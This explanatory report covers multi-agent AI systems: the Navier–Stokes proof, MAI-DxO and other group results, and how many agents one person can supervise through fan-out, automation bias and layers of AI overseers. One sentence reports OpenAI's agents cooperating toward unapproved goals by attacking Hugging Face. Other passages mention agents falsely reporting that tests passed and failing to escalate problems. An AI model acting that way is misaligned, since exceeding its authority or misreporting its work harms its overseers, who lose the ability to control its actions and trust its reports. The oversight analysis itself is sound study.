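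The quality of the planner matters a great deal. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026), an orchestrator with 8 billion weights that reasoned before it acted scored about 23% on general research tasks, whether its subagents had 1.7 billion weights or 32 billion. In one version of the flag game, a manager that saw none of the flag had to decide from eight observers' reports. With the same observers, GPT-5.4 was right 57% of the time in this role and GPT-4o about 48%. A plan can also shift costs to the workers. In Cursor's experiment, Fable 5 spent slightly less on planning than Opus 4.8, but its workers used several times as many tokens, and the whole run cost substantially more.

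Brooks favoured a "surgical team", in which specialists support one lead programmer. Wu and colleagues built a version for agents, with a central coordinator. On five web applications, it completed 86% of the required functions, compared with 82% for Claude Code. It used about as many tokens but took a third longer, so the extra structure helped only a little.

A planner does harm when it knows less than the agents it directs. In the robot experiments in *DynaHMRC* (2026), a central planner misjudged how far the work had progressed, leaving the whole team idle. Robots generally did better when they planned for themselves and consulted the team only occasionally. Delays also do more harm under a fixed plan. In Mieczkowski and colleagues' experiment, the slowest agent typically finished 2.6 seconds after the average one when the work was preassigned, but only 1.4 seconds after when agents could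 choose their own tasks. Wang and colleagues found that a manager can become a bottleneck when agents share a search for one good solution. Leaders who emerged without being appointed also made results worse on the complex tasks in *Silo-Bench*.

Many arrangements lie between full central control and none. *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) varied the size of agents' tasks and the share of tasks given to a decentralised group. No setting was best in every field, and in some fields the setting made little difference.

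Agents may also need a planner because they have not yet learned to work well without one. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents work together efficiently when they use each other as tools, with a clear request and a clear result. They still have difficulty with long-lived colleagues with their own goals and no defined rank. Training in cooperation could reduce that difficulty and make looser groups more practical.

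## How large groups of agents have done against people

Controlled experiments mostly compare groups of agents with other agents. The evidence comparing them with people comes from a handful of well-known cases, few of which were set up as fair tests. Judging each case requires knowing which people the agents had to beat, who checked the result and whether anyone tried a single agent.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

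The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. For a fluid of constant density they are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f, with ∇ · u = 0,

where u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure (divided by density), ν its viscosity, or internal friction, and f any outside force. The left side is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid, and the second condition means that the fluid cannot be compressed. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which they call blowup. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

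OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that blowup can happen. Specifically, the company's paper, *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, states that for every positive viscosity, some flow starts from rest and develops unbounded velocity in finite time while its kinetic energy stays bounded. The energy can stay bounded because the fast-moving region shrinks. For example, if the region's speed doubles each time its volume falls to an eighth, its energy halves. The flow OpenAI's agents found is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches into an ever thinner thread.

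The hard part is keeping the outside force smooth. It is easy to write down a velocity that blows up and use the equation to calculate the force that would produce it, but that force would normally blow up too. In the agents' solution, the terms for acceleration, pressure and viscosity become enormous near the singularity but cancel so precisely that the remaining force stays smooth. The official problem has four versions. Versions A and B state that a fluid with no outside force always stays smooth, while C and D state that a fluid can break down when a smooth outside force is allowed. OpenAI proved C and D, which resolves the prize problem but leaves open whether a fluid can blow up without an outside force.

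On 1 September, after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, OpenAI set groups of agents to work on all the open ones. Separate groups tried to prove and to disprove that fluids stay smooth. About 100 agents settled a related question in roughly 50 hours, proving that a fluid without viscosity, described by the Euler equations, can blow up even with no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution and switched them to a further-trained version of the model partway through. A group of about 10,000 found the proof 88 hours after the first launch. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean, which checked every step.

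The work on Navier–Stokes took about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages. If 10,000 agents ran throughout, each sent about three messages an hour and wrote some 48,000 tokens for every message. Most of their effort therefore probably went into their own reasoning. (Output tokens leave out what the agents read, which may have been the larger cost of coordination.)

On this one problem, the agents beat a whole research field. But nobody had organised the field's mathematicians into a single effort, and for most of those 90 years they had no comparable tools. Patel estimates that one person thinking full-time would need 4,000 years to get through 130 billion tokens. That is a lot of thought for one problem, but the estimate measures volume, not quality, and 4,000 years is only a few per cent of the person-years in Genewein and colleagues' definition of superintelligence.

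Two people using AI offer a closer comparison. Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and his collaborator Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working in his spare time, announced solutions to three closely related problems the night before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster wrote that a mathematician and a language model could now do all this work in a month. Their results included blowup for the Euler equations with an outside force, which Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* describes as a stepping stone to Navier–Stokes. The pair took longer than OpenAI and did not solve the full problem, but they came surprisingly close to what 10,000 agents did.

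The two efforts were also not fully independent, since rumours about the pair's work prompted OpenAI to start. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before its release, and that the proofs differ significantly. It cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped train its models.

OpenAI has not checked whether a single agent or a smaller group would have been enough. Its executives put the cost of the solution in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The Euler result, the closest thing to a smaller trial, took about 5,000 agent-hours, whereas 10,000 agents running for 88 hours would use 880,000. So 100 agents were enough for one major open problem, although OpenAI had picked it as an easier one, and the larger group could build on the Euler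 solution.

### A medical panel played by one model

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) presents a version of MAI-DxO, the Microsoft diagnostic system often described as a team of AI doctors, in which one language model plays all five members. "Dr. Hypothesis" keeps a list of the three most likely diseases and updates their probabilities after every finding. "Dr. Test-Chooser" picks up to three tests that would best distinguish between them. "Dr. Challenger" looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, "Dr. Stewardship" opposes expensive tests that would reveal little, and "Dr. Checklist" looks for inconsistencies and invalid test names. After discussion, the panel asks the patient questions, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis. Because one model supplies every opinion, the panel resembles a single agent with a library of skills as much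 as it resembles a real group.

The test is a simulation built from 304 difficult cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case starts with two or three sentences about a patient. A second model, the gatekeeper, holds the full case file and reveals a finding only when the panel requests it. If the file doesn't contain the answer, the gatekeeper invents a plausible one. A third model grades the final diagnosis on a five-point scale, and a four or five counts as correct because the treatment would be largely the same as for the true diagnosis. When Microsoft's own physicians regraded 112 diagnoses, they disagreed with this grader on five.

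One patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, suspected an antibiotic, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. The panel considered early on which poisons a patient might find in a hospital, asked about them, and confirmed the right diagnosis for $795.

Microsoft published a newer version of the system in *Science* in October 2026 and presented it in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The system diagnosed 83.2% of the hard cases correctly, compared with 36.1% for physicians, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*. On 325 more typical cases from emergency departments, the system scored 80.3% and physicians scored 46.8%.

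These physicians were generalists working alone, whereas hard cases like these normally go to specialists or whole teams, according to UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*. The physicians could use reference materials. In the 2025 test, 21 physicians without them averaged 19.9% on 56 of the cases, and the best reached 41%. The two tests differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that physicians' scores depend a good deal on what they are allowed to consult. Nori and colleagues ask whether the right comparison is an individual physician or a hospital-like team.

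MAI-DxO is unusual among these cases because Microsoft also tested the models with just a short prompt and no panel. The table combines figures from UA.News and Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica*. The last column shows how much of the lead over the physicians disappears without the panel.

| Model and cases | Alone | With the panel | Panel's share of the lead over physicians |
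|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, hard cases | 78.9% | about 83% | about 9% |
| GPT-5.5, hard cases | 72% | almost 87% | about 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, hard cases | 46.4% | almost 69% | about 70% |
| GPT-5.5, emergency cases | about 85% | about 85% | almost none |

With the strongest models, most of the advantage over physicians comes from the model itself rather than the panel. The panel made the most difference for the weakest model. With GPT-5, it also cut the estimated cost of testing per hard case by about $3,000, from $8,400.

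Even these shares may overstate the panel's benefit. GPT-5.5 did worse alone than the older GPT-5, so the short prompt may have suited GPT-5.5 badly. A single agent told to keep a ranked list of diseases, look for contrary evidence and avoid wasteful tests might close much of the gap. The closest to a real group was a 2025 variant in which several panels worked on a case separately and another panel chose among their diagnoses. With o3, this variant raised accuracy from 81.9% to 85.5%, but the tests cost about 50% more.

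Scores on the emergency cases may have been close to the highest possible. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* reports that clinicians reviewed 71 of the reference diagnoses and corrected 13, or 18%. If the unreviewed diagnoses contain nearly as many errors, even a perfect diagnostician could not score much above 85%. All the emergency patients were ill enough to be admitted to hospital, and the hard cases included no healthy patients either. The results therefore give little idea of how often the system would diagnose a disease in a healthy person.

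### Hypotheses and laboratory tests

Google's AI co-scientist proposes hypotheses for researchers to test, rather than answering questions with known answers. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues described the design in *Towards an AI co-scientist* (2025, formally published in 2026). A scientist states a research goal, and a supervising agent assigns other agents to generate hypotheses, criticise them, group similar ones and improve the most promising.

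A ranking agent then runs a tournament. It compares two hypotheses at a time, sometimes through a simulated debate, and adjusts their Elo ratings, which chess organisations use for players. If hypotheses A and B have ratings R(A) and R(B), the expected chance that A wins is

1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A))/400)).

A hypothesis rated 200 points above another has a 76% chance of beating it. An unexpected win changes the ratings more than an expected one, and highly rated hypotheses go on to further rounds of improvement.

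The tournament lets the agents sort many ideas without a verifier, but the judge is also a language model and may make the same mistakes as the agents that proposed the ideas, so the real check came from laboratory experiments. Some of the drugs the system suggested for acute myeloid leukaemia inhibited cancer cells in a dish, and some of the targets it suggested for liver scarring looked promising in lab-grown tissue. The system also proposed an explanation of how a type of mobile DNA spreads between species of bacteria. Researchers at Imperial College London had already reached the same explanation in experiments they had not yet published.

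The last result is the most impressive compared with human work, because the researchers' experiments had taken years and the system needed days. However, the researchers had already found the right question, and their earlier publications contained part of the answer. The drug results show that the suggestions were worth testing, but they are far from establishing a treatment, and human experts helped choose which suggestions to test. Google compared the system with single models and with experts' own proposals, but scored them using the system's own Elo ratings. It is therefore still uncertain whether the group has better ideas than one agent or a good laboratory.

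### The Bun port

In July 2026, AI agents ported Bun, a program that developers use to run JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Porting suits large groups of agents well because the old program defines the correct behaviour, its tests can verify the new program, and agents can translate many files at the same time. The old code also contains most of the design decisions, and making those is a large part of a programmer's job.

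No team of programmers did the same Bun port for comparison, so any human baseline is an estimate of how long they would have taken. The port is therefore better evidence of speed than of ability. Cursor's SQLite experiment had no human competitors either.

### Moltbook and the Superminds Test

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post and comment much as people do on Reddit. It has had far more members than OpenAI's group. The Superminds Test looked for collective intelligence on Moltbook and found little collective reasoning, which suggests that large numbers alone are not enough to produce it.

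The Moltbook results are evidence against the idea that intelligence will emerge once enough agents are connected, but they are weaker evidence against organised groups. Moltbook's agents belong to many different owners who run them for different purposes, and the network gives them no common task. Agents get no particular reward for answering a hard question well, and later agents may never read the answer. Human strangers on a social network would probably not prove many theorems either. Moltbook's agents also run on ordinary public models, whereas the agents OpenAI used for mathematics were copies of an unreleased model much stronger than any of these.

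### What the successful groups had in common

The clearest difference is whether the agents share a goal. Every agent in the Navier–Stokes group worked on the same problem, and OpenAI could move thousands of them to a promising approach when one appeared. MAI-DxO's panel has a single patient and must agree on the next step. On Moltbook, nobody decides what the agents should work on, so effort doesn't accumulate on any one problem.

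A way to check results matters more as a group grows. Ten thousand agents produce many false leads, but others can follow a mathematical proof line by line, and Lean can settle any remaining doubt. MAI-DxO did well without being told whether its diagnosis was right, so a verifier is not necessary to outperform people. But the system gained little from extra opinions once the model was good. The co-scientist is an intermediate case, because its tournament can rank hundreds of ideas quickly but the laboratory can test only a few.

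Training agents to cooperate may explain why 10,000 of them were manageable. According to Understanding AI, attempts to get agents to cooperate had not worked very well as recently as 2025. The smaller systems coordinate their agents through written roles. Agents can also cooperate toward goals that nobody approved, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face.

None of these cases isolates a single condition. OpenAI's group had a shared goal, checkable results and training in cooperation, but it also had the best model, the largest budget and researchers who redirected it. The experiments with equal budgets are better evidence that checking and sharing help. The contrast with Moltbook mainly shows that having many agents does not help by itself.

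### Which yardsticks agents have passed

Agents have gone furthest in mathematics, where they solved a problem that had defeated every individual expert and an entire research community. In medicine, MAI-DxO has outperformed generalists working alone, but only in written simulations, and nobody has yet compared it with specialists or a hospital team. The co-scientist has produced ideas that scientists consider worth testing, and agents completed the Bun port, a large job for which there is no human team's result to compare. All of these achievements are far narrower than superintelligence as Genewein and colleagues define it.

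Most of the success seems to come from the model rather than the group. MAI-DxO is the only case with a usable measurement, and the strongest models there comfortably beat the physicians without a panel. For Navier–Stokes, there is only Brown's estimate that the group accounts for less than a tenth of the success, which is consistent with the medical results.

Running the same model on Navier–Stokes with one agent, 100 and 1,000 would have given a much better answer. This comparison is harder now that the proof is public, since newer models may learn it in training and any agent with internet access can look it up. A fair test would need another open problem and a developer willing to pay for several attempts, some of them likely to fail.

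## How many agents one person can supervise

OpenAI's researchers could redirect thousands of agents at once during the Navier–Stokes run, but nobody could have read all the messages the agents sent. A person usefully supervises an agent only if they notice when it needs attention and deal with the problem in time. Management theorists in the 1930s tried to calculate how many subordinates one person could handle, and engineers later tried to do the same for robots.

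### Graicunas's count of relationships

In 1933, the management consultant V. A. Graicunas published a formula that counts three kinds of relationship: the manager with each subordinate alone, the subordinates with each other, and the manager with each subordinate while some of the others are present. If there are n subordinates, the other n − 1 can each be present or absent when the manager deals with one of them. That makes 2^(n−1) combinations for each subordinate, including the one where nobody else is there.

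| Relationship | Formula | 4 subordinates | 5 subordinates | 12 subordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager with one subordinate alone | n | 4 | 5 | 12 |
| One subordinate with another (A's dealings with B and B's with A count separately) | n(n − 1) | 12 | 20 | 132 |
| Manager with one subordinate while others are present | n(2^(n−1) − 1) | 28 | 75 | 24,564 |
| Total | n(2^(n−1) + n − 1) | 44 | 100 | 24,708 |

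Adding a fifth subordinate increases the staff by a quarter but more than doubles the number of relationships, which seemed a good reason to stop at four or five. But the formula counts every possible relationship and ignores how much attention each one takes. *The megamanager era* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the average American manager now has 12 direct reports, which the formula converts to 24,708 relationships. If each took one minute a week, the manager would need 412 hours in a 168-hour week, so nearly all of them must take no time.

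Graicunas's count of relationships is an even worse guide to how many AI agents one person can supervise than to how many people. Agents that never exchange messages have no relationships with each other, and a person who speaks only to an orchestrator has one direct relationship, however many workers there are. But Graicunas was right that subordinates can make work for their manager by getting in each other's way, as Cursor's agents did when they edited the same files.

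### Spans in firms today

The average of 12 is well above the 2013 level, although Lichtenberg credits the data to both the US Bureau of Labor Statistics and the polling company Gallup, so its origin is unclear. Individual divisions can also differ widely from the average. Meta's applied AI engineering division, for example, has 50 employees per manager, about twice what companies used to consider the outer limit.

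Companies have increased the number of people each manager supervises, mainly by cutting middle managers to save money and speed up decisions. Software helps the remaining managers by arranging schedules, summarising performance reviews and tracking deadlines. Coaching limits how many people a manager can supervise, because inexperienced employees need a lot of it and a manager can't give it to a dozen people at once. In a survey by the consultancy Gartner, 75% of human-resources leaders said managers were already overwhelmed.

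A supervisor's time limits how many agents one person can supervise, though the number might be higher than for people because agents need no career advice. A manager who spends an entire 40-hour week on 12 people has three hours and 20 minutes for each, and with 50 people only 48 minutes. A manager can supervise a large group only when its members can do good work for most of the week without the manager. Robotics researchers built this condition into a formula.

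### Fan-out

Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003) defined a robot's neglect time as how long a person can ignore it before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Their example is a simple robot that travels in a given direction until it reaches a rock or a tree, then stops and waits. Its neglect time depends on how dense the obstacles are. Interaction time is how long the person needs to get the robot working properly again, including the time to understand what went wrong.

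With a neglect time of NT and an interaction time of IT, a robot needs the person for IT out of every NT + IT minutes. Fan-out, the number of such robots that one person can keep working, is therefore

(NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1.

If a robot can work alone for 30 minutes and then needs five minutes of attention, one person can run seven such robots, attending to one while the other six work.

Increasing neglect time doesn't always increase fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that takes its instructions in formal logic. It might work alone for much longer, but writing the instructions could take so long that the person gains nothing. If neglect time rose from 30 to 60 minutes and interaction time rose from 5 to 15, fan-out would fall from seven to five. People who write long, detailed instructions for AI agents face the same trade-off. A robot can also have a longer neglect time because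 it is slow, which doesn't get the work done any sooner.

The formula treats interaction time as fixed, but interaction time tends to rise with the number of robots because the person has more to remember about each one. Some jobs also have too little work for all the robots a person could supervise, such as when there are three robots but only two targets to reach.

Neglect time also depends on the operator, who will check on a robot early if they distrust it and late if they trust it too much. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) therefore separates how long a robot can work alone from how long its operator thinks it can. In a test of this idea, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated how many robots people could run, and the error grew with the gap between those two times.

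Suppose the robot in the earlier example can work alone for 30 minutes, but a nervous operator returns to it after ten. That operator can run only 10/5 + 1 = 3 robots. An overconfident operator who returns after an hour appears to run 13, but each robot spends the second half of that hour idle or going wrong. On average, six of the 13 are doing nothing useful, so the operator still has only seven working robots but believes all 13 are working.

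### Waiting and failing to notice

The basic formula also assumes that the operator responds at once. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) add two delays. A robot may have to queue while the operator helps another one, or the operator may not realise that it needs help, which human-factors researchers call a loss of situation awareness. With a total waiting time of WT, fan-out becomes

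NT / (IT + WT) + 1.

If the robot in the example waits two minutes in a queue and another three because the operator hasn't noticed it, fan-out falls from seven to 30/10 + 1 = 4.

To measure these delays, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most of them with flying experience, each supervise four simulated drones on a mission to attack air defences. The drones flew themselves, and the operators dealt with changes of plan, seven in an easy half-hour session and 13 in a hard one. On average, solving a problem took 82 seconds, queueing took 35 seconds, and the delay from not noticing was 264 seconds. Including these delays lowered the predicted number of drones one operator could supervise by 36% to 67%, depending on what help the computer gave.

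The drop was 36% even in the most automated version, in which the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. The worst results came from a version that highlighted busy periods in the schedule and suggested how to avoid them. Operators became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they stopped noticing what the drones were doing. A dashboard for AI agents could easily have the same effect if it keeps suggesting small improvements.

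Only three people used each version, and everyone supervised four drones, so the predicted limits are calculations that nobody tested with more than four drones. But the basic result is plausible and important. An operator who knows exactly how to fix every problem can still supervise poorly by looking in the wrong place.

### One commander and a hundred robots

The formula gives small numbers, but *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can supervise 100 robots. The evidence comes from a field exercise that DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran at Fort Campbell in November 2021. A "swarm commander" in a virtual-reality headset sent small drones and wheeled robots through a mock town to gather information and find a target. Printed codes represented bombs, enemies and civilians, so the robots could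 recognise them easily.

Two commanders took turns over the 12 shifts with usable data. Sensors recorded their heart rate, breathing, posture and voice, and the noise around them. Every five seconds, an algorithm turned these readings into a workload score from 0 to 100. Scores of 60 or more counted as overload, and 377 of the 12,181 usable scores, or about 3%, reached that level.

Workload depended more on what went wrong than on the number of vehicles. The longest overload, just over four minutes, came when the wireless network was failing and the commander was trying to use 30 simulated vehicles. On a day when important visitors were watching, the commander started with 91 real vehicles and was overloaded for 16% of the first 35 minutes. After the visitors left, the team added 30 simulated vehicles, and overload fell below 5%.

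The robots' autonomy made this possible. The team wrote a mission plan in advance, and on the visitors' day it launched the swarm with only eight "tactics", such as surveying a building. Software could choose suitable vehicles near each place, and the vehicles found their own routes and tried to get around obstructions. When they had finished, the drones flew back to the launch area, and the wheeled robots waited where they were for a new task. In an article from Oregon State University, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback who picks a play and makes small adjustments. When commanders had to choose vehicles one by one, the work became tedious and error-prone. One commander felt "red lined" while picking simulated drones from a list that also contained real ones, because launching a real drone by mistake could have injured people nearby.

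One person could handle a hundred robots by commanding them in groups, even though fan-out suggests far fewer. The formula assumes that each robot needs separate attention. If each group of ten robots carries out one command together and can work for 30 minutes before it needs five minutes of attention, the operator can run seven groups, or 70 robots. One person can also supervise more AI agents when they all do the same kind of work and have the same kinds of problem.

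The study supports a narrower conclusion than a plain yes. Both commanders had helped to build the system. The largest swarm, with 140 real and 50 simulated vehicles, had two commanders, and other people changed batteries, watched for accidents and told the commander what to do next. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), from the same DARPA programme, divides the human work into five roles, including a swarm operator, a swarm health engineer and field support staff. The study mainly measured how hard the commanders worked, so it provides little evidence about how many problems they missed. Much of the job was visual, but an eye tracker didn't fit with the headset, so Adams and colleagues estimated visual workload from a model of someone supervising a single aircraft.

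### How people supervise coding agents

Most of the data on how people supervise AI agents comes from coding agents. Anthropic's Claude Code normally asks for permission before each action, but users can choose to approve everything automatically. New users do this in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which reports on a study by Anthropic. According to the personal wiki jc-aiwiki, the same study found that people who have used the tool about 750 times approve everything automatically in more than 40% of sessions. They also interrupt the agent more often, with the rate rising from 5% to about 9%.

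Experienced users thus seem to stop approving every step and watch for a reason to step in. That can be good supervision, since a person who clicks "yes" a hundred times an hour probably isn't reading much, but it can also be complacency. A user who turns on automatic approval doesn't check each action beforehand but may still read the finished code. To tell good supervision from bad, researchers would have to count the errors each kind of user lets through.

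The study also gives a rough idea of neglect times. jc-aiwiki reports that the median turn, in which the agent works until it stops or the user interrupts, lasted about 45 seconds. If the user then needs 45 seconds to read the result and reply, fan-out is two. The longest one in a thousand turns rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. If the user spent five minutes on the agent after each 45-minute turn, fan-out would be ten. The number of agents one person can manage could therefore vary widely between jobs.

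It is harder to establish how many agents people run at once. Anthropic later analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from 235,000 people and reported that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, but they could spend that time running one agent or five at once.

Some evidence suggests that checking has not kept up with output. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) collects several studies of software developers. Faros AI's telemetry from more than 10,000 developers showed that they wrote more code with AI, but their companies delivered software no faster. In a 2024 survey by Google's DORA research group, each 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% less software delivered and 7.2% less stability. Too little time for review could explain both results, but so could other causes, and neither study measured how carefully anyone read the code.

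People's impressions are a poor substitute for such a measurement. In a 2025 experiment by METR, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks, with AI tools allowed on some and forbidden on others. The tools made them 19% slower, but they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Coding agents have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown may no longer hold, but developers' misjudgment of their own speed is more likely to persist. Someone supervising ten agents could misjudge their own supervision just as badly.

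### Tired supervisors and trusted machines

People get worse at watching for rare events the longer they do it, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Fan-out does not account for this decline. Norman Mackworth published the classic demonstration in 1948, after wartime concerns about radar operators who missed faint signals. In two-hour sessions, volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank dial in equal steps, one per second, and pressed a key on the rare occasions when it jumped a double step. They missed noticeably more of the double jumps after the first half hour, although the jumps were no harder to see.

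Reading an agent's work is more varied than watching a dial, so the decline may be slower. But a reviewer who has just approved forty correct changes is in a similar position to someone watching a dial, and better agents make errors rarer. A person who can supervise a certain number of agents for 30 minutes, the length of each of Cummings and Mitchell's sessions, may therefore not be able to supervise as many for a full day.

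Automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's judgement in place of one's own, is a different problem that can affect even someone who is fresh and paying attention. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored instruments in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out a problem, students with the aid missed it more often than students without one. When the aid recommended something wrong, many of them did it, even though other instruments they knew to be reliable showed it was a mistake.

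An agent's message that all tests have passed is the supervisor's equivalent of the cockpit aid. It saves time when it is true, but when it is false, a reviewer who has learned to trust it may do worse than one who never received it. Tools that let a person supervise more agents per hour can therefore reduce the share of errors that the person catches, so a higher fan-out is not always an improvement.

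### The novelty bottleneck

Liang gives a reason to doubt that better agents will make these limits unimportant. He divides a task into E decisions and assumes that a fraction ν (nu) of them are new, meaning that the agent cannot work out what the person wants from what it already knows. For example, someone writing an app may not need to tell an agent how to store a password safely, but only they can say whether customers should be able to share an account.

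The person has to specify what they want in the new decisions, check the agent's work, correct its errors and divide up the task. Liang assumes that each of these grows in proportion to the task, so the total human effort is

H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E,

where the three values of c are the effort per decision of checking, correcting and dividing. A better agent makes the bracket smaller, but a task twice as long still takes twice the effort. In Liang's simulations, with 30% of decisions new, a more capable agent cut human effort from 0.84 to 0.36 units per decision. Effort stops growing with the task only if all four terms in the bracket fall to zero.

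Liang acknowledges that the proportional growth is built into the assumptions, so the simulations can't confirm it. The limit also depends on those assumptions, and it might not hold if one general instruction could settle hundreds of later decisions or if automatic tests could replace much of the checking. An agent that learned a person's preferences during the job would also need to ask less and less, which Liang considers the most likely way for the theory to fail.

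A second part of the argument is that errors build up over a long job. If each step succeeds with probability p, then k steps in a row all succeed with probability p^k. To keep the chance of success between checks above 80%, a person must check every four steps when p is 95%, every 22 steps when it is 99% and every 223 when it is 99.9%. A job of 1,000 steps therefore needs about 250, 45 or four checks. As Liang says, the number of checks grows with the length of the job. The growth is linear, but a supervisor needs only about a tenth as many checks when reliability rises from 99% to 99.9%.

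New decisions are harder to eliminate, because even a perfectly reliable agent can't know a preference that nobody has told it. Faster agents also reach these decisions more often. Suppose an agent makes 200 decisions an hour and 2% of them are new. It needs a person four times an hour, or eight times if it becomes twice as fast. One person can then supervise only half as many agents, but each agent does twice as much, so the total work that person can supervise stays the same.

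### One reviewer and five agents

Suppose each agent produces four items an hour, such as changes to a program, and a person needs three minutes to review each one. Each agent then takes up 12 minutes of the reviewer's time every hour, so five agents take up the full hour.

If an agent takes 15 minutes to produce an item and a person takes three to review it, the fan-out formula gives 15/3 + 1 = 6 agents per person. The formula assumes that an agent waits during its review, so each agent completes one item every 18 minutes. If agents start the next item without waiting, each produces four an hour, and the reviewer can keep up with only five agents.

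Five is also too many in practice, because the items don't arrive at regular intervals. The table uses the standard model of a queue with one server, in which items arrive at random and some take much longer to review than others.

| Agents | Share of the hour spent reviewing | Average wait before review begins |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 2 minutes |
| 3 | 60% | 4.5 minutes |
| 4 | 80% | 12 minutes |
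| 5 | 100% | Grows without limit |

With five agents, the reviewer never makes up for time lost on a difficult item, so the backlog keeps growing. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators' performance worsened significantly once they were busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard, the reviewer should have three agents. A reviewer with 50 agents would receive 200 items an hour and have 18 seconds for each, unless they read only a selection.

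The example assumes that the items have nothing to do with each other. Suppose instead that every pair of agents causes one conflict an hour, and that the reviewer needs two minutes to sort it out. With n agents there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the reviewer needs

12n + n(n − 1)

minutes an hour. Four agents now fill the whole hour, and five would need 80 minutes. Conflicts grow much more slowly here than Graicunas's relationships, but they still reduce the number of agents that one person can supervise.

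### Why there is no single number

Review time makes the most difference to how many agents one person can supervise. Some work is very quick to check, like the plot of the fly's legs that the biologists used to test their agent's labels. If each agent produces four items an hour and each item takes 15 seconds to check, one person can supervise up to 60 agents. If each item is instead a legal argument that takes half an hour to read, a single agent produces twice as much as that person can check.

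How long a careful person should spend on each item also depends on how much harm a mistake could do. Three minutes may be enough to review the wording of a button but far too little for a change to a payment system. Skill affects review time too. Adams and colleagues' commanders, who had spent years developing their system, probably needed less time than a newcomer would.

Published figures also describe different kinds of supervision. The manager's 12 direct reports check much of their own work, the swarm commander gave orders to groups of robots, and the reviewer reads everything that five agents produce.

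An organisation has to measure how many of its own agents one person can supervise. Olsen and Goodrich describe two ways of doing this for robots. One is to add robots until the team stops doing better. The other is to give a person more robots than they can handle and count how many are working properly at any moment. The second method is risky with AI agents, because an agent taking the wrong approach looks just as busy as one taking the right approach. A safer test would be to plant known errors in the agents' work and add agents until the reviewer starts to miss too many errors. The organisation would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the task or the model, since either change could alter how much the agents produce and how hard their mistakes are to find.

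## Can layers of managers and AI overseers extend human control?

If a careful reviewer can keep up with about five agents, an organisation that wants to run five hundred has to put something between the reviewer and the agents. It can add layers of supervisors, let a filter choose what the reviewer sees, or have other AI systems do the checking. All three save attention by making the reviewer rely on work they have not checked.

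### Passing hard cases upward

In 2000 the economist Luis Garicano published a model that explains why organisations have layers at all. Learning to solve a problem takes time, so it would be wasteful for everyone to learn the rare ones. In the model, workers learn the common problems and pass the rest to a manager, who learns some rarer ones and passes up whatever remains. If workers solve a share F of their cases, and a manager needs h times as long for a hard case as a worker needs for an ordinary one, the manager can serve

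n = 1 / (h × (1 − F))

workers. Suppose an agent finishes an item every 15 minutes and handles 90% of them without help, and its supervisor spends three minutes on each of the others. Then h is 0.2, and one supervisor can serve 50 agents.

Each added layer multiplies the reduction in human work. A million such agents produce four million items an hour. If the agents settle 90% of these themselves, and each of five layers of AI supervisors settles 90% of the items that reach it, only four an hour reach the person at the top.

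Passing problems up the hierarchy works only if agents recognise the ones they can't solve. The agent that used one fly to stand in for a whole group had a plausible answer, so it did not pass the problem up. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) notes that current models tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong. The agents' worst mistakes may therefore never reach the managers above them.

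Garicano's reason for having layers is also weaker for AI, because an AI's knowledge is very easy to copy. A supervisor that is a copy of its workers knows no more than they do, so it helps only if it has more context, time or authority. Layers make more sense when the workers run a cheap model and the supervisors an expensive one, or when the workers don't know what the person at the top wants.

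### How much intent survives six layers

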